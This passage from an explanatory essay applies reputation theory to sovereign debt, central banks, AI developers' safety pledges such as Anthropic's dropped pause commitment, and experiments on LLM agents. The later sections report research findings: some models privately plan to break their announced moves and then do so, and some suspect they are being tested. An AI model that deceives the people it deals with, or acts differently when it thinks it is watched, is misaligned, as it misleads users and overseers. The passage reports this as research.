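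A default therefore reduces the government's reputation to zero, but lenders know a committed government may since have taken over. Suppose each year an opportunistic government has a 20% chance of defaulting, and either type has a 3% chance of turning into the other. Without another default, the reputation is 3% after one year, 20% after five, 48% after ten and 81% after twenty. It never passes 87%, because a government that was committed last year may not be now. In Amador and Phelan's equilibrium, by contrast, the chance of default varies over time, and reputation stops rising at a "graduation date", a fixed time after the last default.

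Lenders may also care how much they lost in a default and why. In a companion paper, *Reputation and Partial Default*, Amador and Phelan allow governments to repay part of what they owe, and find that larger losses for lenders lead to higher interest rates on later loans. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* distinguishes an excusable default, which lenders more or less expected in bad circumstances, from a repudiation, which they regard as a betrayal. This would explain why most defaults are partial and many governments can soon borrow again.

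Michael Tomz's 2007 book on three centuries of international lending distinguishes between types of borrower. Investors know little about a new borrower, so they charge it higher interest until it has a record of repayment. A fair-weather borrower pays in good times and defaults in bad ones. Its reputation changes when it does something investors did not expect, such as paying through a depression or defaulting in a boom.

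Reliable and fair-weather governments both pay in good years, so investors learn nothing from those payments about which type a government is. Suppose investors think the two types are equally likely, and that a reliable government pays in a depression 90% of the time and a fair-weather one 20%. By Bayes' rule, a single payment in a depression raises the probability that the government is reliable from 50% to 82%.

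Tomz tested the theory against the main alternatives and found little evidence that threats of trade sanctions or military force kept governments repaying their debts. Gersovitz (2009) summarises the book's case the same way in *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation*.

Interest rates give the theory some support. Luis Catão and Rui Mano found that countries that defaulted between 1870 and 1938 paid an average of 2.5 percentage points more on new debt, and that this penalty shrank to 1.5 points after five years (IMF 2015). Part of the penalty may arise because a default can reveal that the economy is weaker than lenders thought, rather than because lenders doubt the government's willingness to pay.

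The amount of credit is more informative than its price. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) uses data on 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign creditors provided to 120 emerging and developing countries between 1970 and 2020. Earlier studies mostly relied on total debt flows and put the typical exclusion from credit after a default at three to seven years. But a country can receive new loans while repaying even more to old lenders, which looks like exclusion in the totals. In the loan-level data, the median exclusion is only nine months, and about two-thirds of defaulters obtain some new credit within a year.

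Graf von Luckner and Horn found that after a default, more than half of a country's private foreign creditors never lend to it again. New credit falls by 53% on average and by about 90% in the fourth year, and takes more than a decade to recover. Interest rates rise only moderately. Much of the new lending comes from lenders that specialize in troubled countries, and Graf von Luckner and Horn suggest that governments rebuild their reputations by borrowing from them.

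These results are evidence against Eaton and Gersovitz's mechanism in its simple form, because nine months without credit is far too short to make a large debt worth repaying. They fit the gradual recovery in Amador and Phelan's model much better, except that defaulters mostly suffer from a shortage of willing lenders.

### Conduct that others can check

Reputation seems to have worked best where a promise was simple, a breach was easy to see, and somebody other than the promisor kept the record. Government bonds meet all three conditions. Before 1914, investors who knew little about distant governments could also rely on the bank that sold the bonds. *Bonds and Brands* argues that investors paid more for a loan when a leading bank stood behind it. *Bad News Bankers* (Indarte, 2022) shows that when one government defaulted between 1869 and 1914, other governments' bonds moved with the defaulter's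 six times as strongly if the same bank had underwritten them. Because a default could hurt the other bonds a bank had underwritten, banks had a reason to watch borrowers and put pressure on them.

The gold standard was another simple promise, because anyone could see whether a government still exchanged its currency for gold at the fixed rate. Tomz and Wright review a study of ten countries from 1870 to 1914, in which Michael Bordo and Hugh Rockoff found that countries on gold paid 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less to borrow. Later studies that controlled for other policies and risks found no such effect. A visible promise may therefore have added little to what investors could already see in a government's budget.

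Lenders have a harder time spotting trouble when they rely on the borrower's own figures. In February 2025 Senegal's Court of Auditors reported that the country's debt at the end of 2023 had been about 100% of national output, compared with the 74% the previous government had published. Until then, lenders had been using false figures to judge Senegal's promises.

A government may have good reasons to depart from a simple promise in a war or a banking crisis. An escape clause would allow for this, but a vague clause is easy to abuse, and a detailed one makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government has kept its word.

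### Where law replaced reputation

Many countries stopped relying on the government's reputation alone for monetary policy and gave control of interest rates to an independent central bank. One reason may be impatience. In Barro's model, a government with a δ of 1/2 or less inflates from the start, and a minister facing an election may be about that impatient. Another possible reason is that even a more patient government may be harmed by years of public doubt. Rogoff's objection also counts against arrangements that place few limits on policymakers.

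Central banks still needed a visible record under the new laws. New Zealand's 1989 law gave its central bank a published inflation target and allowed the government to dismiss a governor who missed it. In the United Kingdom, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from its target, and a separate statistics office measures inflation.

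Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that, among 16 industrial countries, those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation and no worse growth. But countries whose voters dislike inflation may be more likely both to make their central banks independent and to keep prices stable. Even the Bundesbank, West Germany's independent central bank, described its change of policy in 1974 as part of a strategy agreed with the federal government.

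Legal protection also depends on whether governments respect it. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The law allows this only "for cause", so the dispute was about what counts as cause and who decides, and a central bank's record of low inflation is irrelevant to both questions.

Foreign lenders have never had an equally good substitute for reputation. Governments can issue bonds under another country's law, but Martinez, Roch and colleagues (2022) note in *Sovereign Debt* that such contracts remain difficult to enforce. British colonies before 1914 came closest to having an outside enforcer. According to research that Tomz and Wright cite, the colonies borrowed in London at rates 1 to 1.75 percentage points lower than independent countries did, because investors expected them to repay whatever the state of their economies.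 An independent country can't offer that assurance without giving up some autonomy, so lenders still have to judge it largely by its record.

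## Whether reputation makes AI developers keep safety commitments

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and in some cases stop work if they can't make the models safe. Most of these are voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law requires the company to keep. Anyone who relies on such a promise is in much the same position as a foreign lender to a government.

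### Who is watching

A developer makes its promise before it knows what keeping it will cost. The cost depends mainly on rivals, because a month of extra safety work gives competitors a month to catch up. Several groups watch what the developer does, and each can withhold something it wants:

| Observer | What it can withhold | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Their custom | Released products and press reports |
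| Staff and recruits | Their work | Internal decisions, sometimes in detail |
| Investors | Capital | Accounts and public documents |
| Governments | Contracts and light regulation | What the company publishes or must report |

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) how recruits can enforce good conduct. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top".

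Users are probably a weaker check. An entrant who misjudges the chain store bears the loss herself, but a user who picks a careless developer bears only a tiny part of the added risk of catastrophe. She has good reason to avoid a chatbot that leaks her conversations but very little reason to punish a developer for failing to protect its models well from theft. Investors may gain when a developer drops a promise that was slowing it down.

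Staff see the most of what a developer does, and some have left in protest. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him describing constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that both cared more about beating competitors than about safety. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but feared that competition could push even a careful company to take greater risks.

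Resignations inform outsiders only if people who leave can speak freely. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recall in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* that OpenAI once had contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it, and removed them after the news site Vox exposed them.

### How much a kept promise proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a kept promise should reassure an observer. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for any company.

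Suppose a committed developer always keeps its promises, while an opportunist would keep a particular promise with probability 0.95 because doing so is easy. When an observer sees that promise kept, the odds that the developer is committed are multiplied by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Twenty such promises multiply the odds by 2.8. A single harder promise, which an opportunist would keep with probability 0.2, multiplies them by 5, and it would take 32 of the easy promises to match that. An observer who starts out 20% confident that the developer is committed would be 41% confident after the twenty easy promises and 56% confident after the hard one.

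The calculation for the twenty promises also assumes that the opportunist decides about each one separately. If it keeps them all for one reason, such as wanting to look good before selling shares, twenty kept promises may be little better evidence than one. An analyst should look for occasions when keeping a promise required a large sacrifice, as it does for borrowers who repay in a depression.

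### The record on voluntary commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

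The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect from opportunists, who keep the promises that benefit them. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. Some high scores are also weak evidence that companies kept their promises. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either.

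More recent grades are no better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. eWeek reports that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C, but that both got a D+ for existential safety. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The bans were most costly to keep once defence contracts were on offer, so the reversals are better evidence of whether reputation makes developers keep their commitments than many easy promises kept would be.

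Some developers' safety commitments depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. These clauses make the commitments more realistic, but outsiders then need to know what rivals did to judge whether a developer broke its word.

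### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

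The pledge always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

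Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. However, its version log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company also narrowed the related security standard that month to exclude sophisticated insiders. The log also records small lapses in the first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

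Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

1. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
2. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and now cared more about competitiveness.
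3. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that Anthropic had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't passed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Any promise has this weakness if the promiser decides whether its condition has been met. Karnofsky also expects that some competitors would see a pause by Anthropic as a chance to overtake it.

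The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The existing safeguards stay in the first group. Anthropic also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments", and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen jobs on that understanding. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

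Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change to its safety commitments but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest change is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

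They also point out that the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The old policy resembled tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, which cooperates first. The new one resembles a version that waits for the other side to cooperate, so two players who both use it will never start cooperating. But if no rival would ever have matched Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic would only have lost its position by going first.

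The text has continued to change. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic may still choose to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and was the eighth version in less than three years.

### Two readings of Anthropic's record

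In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, published nine criticisms of Anthropic. His targets included the new scaling policy, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei answered in a long post on X, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces.

In his reply, Amodei listed safety measures from the past year that he says hurt the company commercially. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular, and it put strong biological safeguards on its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three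 of Calvin's nine items better, including the draft bill, but defended the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The expense matters only because it makes an opportunist less likely to imitate the choices. If Mowshowitz is right, an opportunist might have made those several choices too, so they are weaker evidence about the company.

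The criticism sharpened in November, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its pledges and raced to build AI that improves itself. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. The Center for AI Safety announced its support on 18 November in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86* that the Center led the effort and that more than 1,000 people have signed.

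The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed, although their institute's index ranks Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, because a company can be the most careful in its industry without being careful enough.

Anthropic can make a good case for dropping its pledge to pause. Under its old policy it built safeguards that it might not otherwise have built, and it kept them in version 3.0. It changed the pledge openly, before it came due, and explained why. If a pause would only have handed the lead to a less careful company, keeping the pledge could have made the world less safe, and a company that cared about safety would have dropped it.

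Critics also have a strong case. A promise to pause is useful precisely when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models approached the thresholds. By then it had benefited from the trust of recruits and supporters. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company that takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the dangerous circumstances it describes. Critics can also point to one group's finding, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

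Much of this disagreement comes from asking about different types. Suppose an observer gives even odds that Anthropic cares about safety, and thinks a company that does would have dropped the pledge with probability 0.6, compared with 0.9 for an opportunist. After Anthropic drops the pledge, her estimate falls only from 50% to 40%. But if she asks whether Anthropic is the type that keeps its word when doing so requires a sacrifice, and thinks such a company would have dropped the pledge with probability 0.1 and any other with probability 0.8, her estimate falls from 50% to 11%. Amodei's list is relevant mainly to the first question, because most of the items on it are sacrifices the company made rather than earlier promises it kept.

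There is no clear sign that investors penalized Anthropic. The day after the statement, the company launched the largest share offering ever, which Hiscott and Hendrycks say raised more than $81 billion. We don't know what the shares would have sold for without the statement, and investors may have welcomed the greater freedom. Anthropic has lost goodwill elsewhere. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

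### What models of developers predict

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues modelled whether press coverage alone could make developers careful. In their model, developers and users tend to copy whichever strategies are earning the most, and there are no hidden types. A developer makes either a safe product at extra cost or an unsafe one at no extra cost, and earns a benefit whenever a user adopts it. Each user always adopts, never adopts, pays for reports from a good news outlet, or follows a free outlet that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

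Good reporting often sustains safety, but the level of safety rises and falls in cycles. When most developers are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt every product. Unsafe developers then exploit them until news is worth paying for again. In one set of calculations, 39% of starting points led to a state in which all developers were unsafe and nobody adopted their products.

The model's payoffs also show how many users need to check. Let b be what a developer earns from an adoption, c the cost of safety, and q the chance that a report is right. If the other users adopt everything, a developer is indifferent between safe and unsafe products when the share of users who check is

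c / ((2q − 1)b).

With b = 0.4, c = 0.2 and q = 0.9, this is 62.5%. If reports are right only 70% of the time, the formula gives 125%, so being safe isn't worthwhile for developers even if every user checks. The share of safe developers depends on users' payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for a report. She is indifferent between checking and trusting when 88% of developers are safe. Cheaper reports would raise that share, but if all developers were safe, nobody would have a reason to check.

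Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model only harm to the user, such as bad medical advice. Their model therefore gives little reason to expect users to discipline developers over risks to society as a whole.

Reputation does even less to make developers keep their pledges if the race may soon end. Suppose a good safety record gives a developer an extra payoff of 1 per quarter, breaking a pledge would end that payoff permanently, and the developer's discount factor is 0.98 per quarter. Suppose also that each quarter there is some chance that one company gains a decisive lead, after which nobody's record matters.

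| Chance per quarter that the race ends | Value of protecting the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 5% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 7.5 |
| 25% | 2.8 |

A developer would accept a pause that lowers its payoff by 10 if it put the chance at 5%, but not if it put the chance at 10%. The pause may also reduce its chance of winning. If winning is worth 200 and the pause lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the total loss doubles to 20. Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the remarks Calvin criticised, suggests that the company sees the race this way. A developer that believes this may break a pledge for what it considers good reasons.

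Restraint can still benefit a developer if it changes what rivals do. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 2 and the other earns nothing. Each prefers to hold back if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least 1/2, so a developer with a credible reputation for restraint can lead its rival to hold back too.

If racing alone earns 20 instead, a rival that is sure the developer will hold back will race. The developer then needs a reputation for holding back while its rival does and racing if its rival races. This can work if the next quarter counts at least 17/19 (about 0.89) as much as the present one. With the discount factor above, that is true when the race has a 5% chance of ending each quarter, but not when it has a 10% chance. Each developer must also be able to see whether the other is racing, which is difficult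 when the most important models are unreleased.

### Making the promises easier to believe

Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators could help with this, and in September 2026 Amodei promised to let them work inside the company permanently (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

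The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

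Suppose a developer could gain 5 by secretly breaking a promise but would lose a record worth 13.5 if caught. It has a reason to keep the promise only if the chance of discovery is above 37%. Evaluators who raised that chance from 10% to 70% would give it that reason. But they depend on the company for access, much as a vehicle inspector depends on repeat customers, so an analyst should check whether they publish unwelcome findings. In one encouraging case reported by Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

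Simpler promises would also help. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify a goal, the evidence that would show a company has met it, and a way for the public to check. "We will not release a model until this evaluator has tested it for 30 days" is much easier to check than a promise of adequate safeguards. However, keeping an easily checked promise can reveal little about whether a company is committed to safety. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals, launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report. An opportunist would probably have done both. Another goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than hundreds of outside testers have. Meeting that goal would be better evidence of the company's commitment.

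Legal duties matter most where reputation is weakest, as when governments gave control of interest rates to independent central banks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company that can raise $81 billion in one share sale. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company can withdraw a promise before keeping it becomes expensive.

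Amodei's November essay proposes stronger legislation, including outside audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A law that applied to every developer would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. Until such a law exists, developers could promise that any weakening of a commitment will take effect only after a long delay, say a year, and give an outside body the power to enforce the delay. Observers would have time to react, and a developer could not escape a pledge just as a dangerous model was nearly ready.

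## Track records of AI models and agents

Someone who trusts a developer's pledges still has to judge how its AI systems will behave in use. Many of these systems are now agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents hire and pay one another, often without a person checking the other agent first, so people have begun to build ratings and registries for them.

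### What the record belongs to

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a language model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that gives it tools and memory. An owner can change any of these and keep the account name, so an agent's record may describe a different system from the one a customer would be using.

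| Whose record | What can change behind it | Who loses if it goes bad |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | Instructions, tools and safeguards | The developer |
| A developer | Staff, training methods and each new model | The developer |
| An agent's account | The model, the tools and the owner | The owner, unless a new account is cheap |
| An owner | Which agents it runs, and how | The owner |

The last column matters because reputation gives a player a reason to behave well only if that player cares about the future. A running copy of a model may exist for a single task. In that case, the patient player is the developer or owner, and the copy behaves well only if they have made it do so. This is an inference from the theory, as are the next three calculations.

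An unannounced update works like the hidden replacements in Ekmekci and colleagues' model. Suppose a customer is 95% sure that an agent is reliable, and thinks each update has an 80% chance of leaving its reliability unchanged and otherwise produces an agent with a 50% chance of being reliable. After one update she should be 86% sure, and after five only 65%. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for networks of agents, under which all earlier evidence expires when a provider changes the model behind a listing, and the agent has to pass new checks. This is safer, but it discards useful evidence if the two versions are similar.

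An AI model's track record is more informative because it combines the behavior of many copies. If one employee cheats, we learn little about her colleagues, but copies with the same instructions share one policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model version has a flaw that makes it cheat in 5% of tasks, while a sound version cheats in 0.1%. If any copy cheats once, the chance of the flaw rises to 85% for every customer. A hundred tasks without cheating would instead lower it from 10% to under 0.1%, even if a hundred different customers each saw only one of them, provided the tasks are varied enough to trigger the flaw.

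Reputation is also more complicated when copies of a model play each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes an approach that treats exact copies as a single agent that decides for every player without remembering what it chose for the others. Under this approach, the agent has no separate opponent whose beliefs it could influence by building a reputation.

This assumes the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched. Some models say they suspect they are being tested, and their test results are then a weaker guide to their behavior in real use.

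### Whether language models respond to a record

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, each told to maximise its own points, in four games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to cheat. In some versions the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. One of these also included the records of the partner's earlier partners, so a player could tell whether a defection had been a justified punishment.

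The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved:

| Arrangement | Share achieved |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| New partners, with the longer record | 23% |
| New partners, with the partner's own record | 32% |
| Same partners throughout | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

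The margins of error on the three middle figures are 10 to 14 points, so the gap between the two kinds of record could be due to chance. The poor results for both kinds are more striking, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement in the table except the single round can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium.

In the prisoners' dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, the models could lose more by cheating than they gained. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1. The cheating stays on the player's record for three rounds, and if partners refuse to cooperate during that time, the player loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95.

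The models did not reward good records, which was part of the problem. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. This may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as the games went on, since partners lacked a history only in the first round. The models often cited uncertainty about the other player's intentions as a reason for their choices. An earlier study of people found the opposite pattern, with more generosity towards those who had helped others than towards those who had helped the giver.

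Records worked much better in an experiment from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where agents described each other's conduct in their own words. In each round, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. No pair met twice, so the recipient could not repay the donor. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

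Zhu and colleagues also varied whether the agents knew when the game would end. Nine agents played 36 rounds in every version, but some prompts gave the number of rounds and others described the game as endless. The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | Endless, no messages | Endless, with messages | Known end, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
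| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

The last four are what Zhu and colleagues call reasoning models. They behaved almost exactly as Selten's induction implies, giving almost nothing once they knew which round was last. People in laboratories, by contrast, usually cooperate in the early rounds. The reasoning models acted as if they expected no partner to reciprocate, so their homemade prior seems to have been close to zero.

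The prompts may have contributed to this result, since they told each agent that it was self-interested and rational, and one version told it to use backward induction. Other models may play differently, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies between providers and between generations of models. Another difficulty is that language models are trained on text about these games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did best in the prisoners' dilemma partly because it is so common in training text.

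Some experiments plant commitment types among the players. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and posted nothing, the others gave it less and less as their messages about it spread. The researchers also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. Most models still earned more than these two because they compared the messages with their own experience. *SODE* (2026) plants the opposite type, agents instructed to keep cooperating, in a society of five whose members never learn whom they are facing. This design can test whether dependable players slow the collapse of cooperation near the game's known end, but not whether others would imitate them to build a reputation, because anonymous players can't have one.

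These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the models played very differently even within the same game. A new model may therefore not respond to a reputation system as an older one did.

### Whether agents do what they announce

A record of kept promises is useful only if a promise means the same thing to everyone. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. It then saw everyone's moves and gave each of the others a trust score, which it could read before the next round.

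How often a model acted against its own announcements depended heavily on the game. When all five agents used the same model, Claude kept every announcement in a game where the lowest effort by any player limits what the group earns, but broke 62% of them in a game where one player has to give something up for everybody's benefit. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Llama between 10% and 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already described the deception in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

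Models sometimes broke their word less often as they gained experience. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Claude broke its word every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second, and between 12% and 28% of the time after that. GPT-5.2 broke its word more than 90% of the time throughout that game, and its rate rose from 10% to more than 30% in the game that needs a volunteer.

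If a model's honesty depends on the situation, it is hard to describe the model as an honest or dishonest type. Observers would need a record for each kind of situation, as investors do with Tomz's fair-weather borrowers. They can learn little about how the model behaves in other games from a spotless record in games where honesty is convenient.

A count of broken promises can also mislead. In the dinner game, Llama agents broke their promises about as often as GPT-5.2 agents, but they did so by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. The Llama agents earned an average of 2.99 each, while the GPT-5.2 agents, which ordered expensive meals, earned 2.00.

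In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Every agent could see who had broken their word, but this didn't correct the mismatch.

### A registry full of forged ratings

The largest attempt to give agents public reputations is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another stores clients' ratings of agents. A third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet running on the main networks when Xiong, Li and colleagues studied the system in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

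| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of forging a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

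Only about 12,000 of the more than 170,000 registered agents offered a working service. Many of the rest were placeholders that owners had created in bulk.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This suggests that one person controls many accounts but doesn't prove it, because a platform might also fund accounts for its real users. Even if some of the flagged reviewers are genuine, ratings are worryingly easy to forge. The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) note in *AgentValve* that a single top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, a score that a client might reasonably require.

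Such a rating is nearly worthless. If half of all agents are honest and every dishonest one can buy a top rating for a few cents, then by Bayes' rule a client who sees a top rating should still think the agent has about a 50% chance of being honest. More than 98% of the ratings included no evidence of a payment or a task. Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems, because an owner could pay its own agent and keep the money.

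The identities are also tokens that owners can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record along with the account. This is also true in Tadelis's market for names, though here the sale is visible on the ledger. The number of registered identities has kept growing and had passed 550,000 by October.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting what a client can lose instead of repairing reputation scores. In their system, agents extend limited credit to those they trust, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such credit connects the payer to the recipient. Suppose honest agents have extended credit of 10 to each of a fraudster's two accounts. Even if the fraudster creates thousands of other accounts that vouch for one another, honest agents have at most 20 at risk. If a payer reports bad service, the credit behind that payment is permanently lost.

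In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. However, newcomers must pay a trusted account for their first connection, so somebody still has to decide which accounts to trust at the start.

### When a good record is worth cashing in

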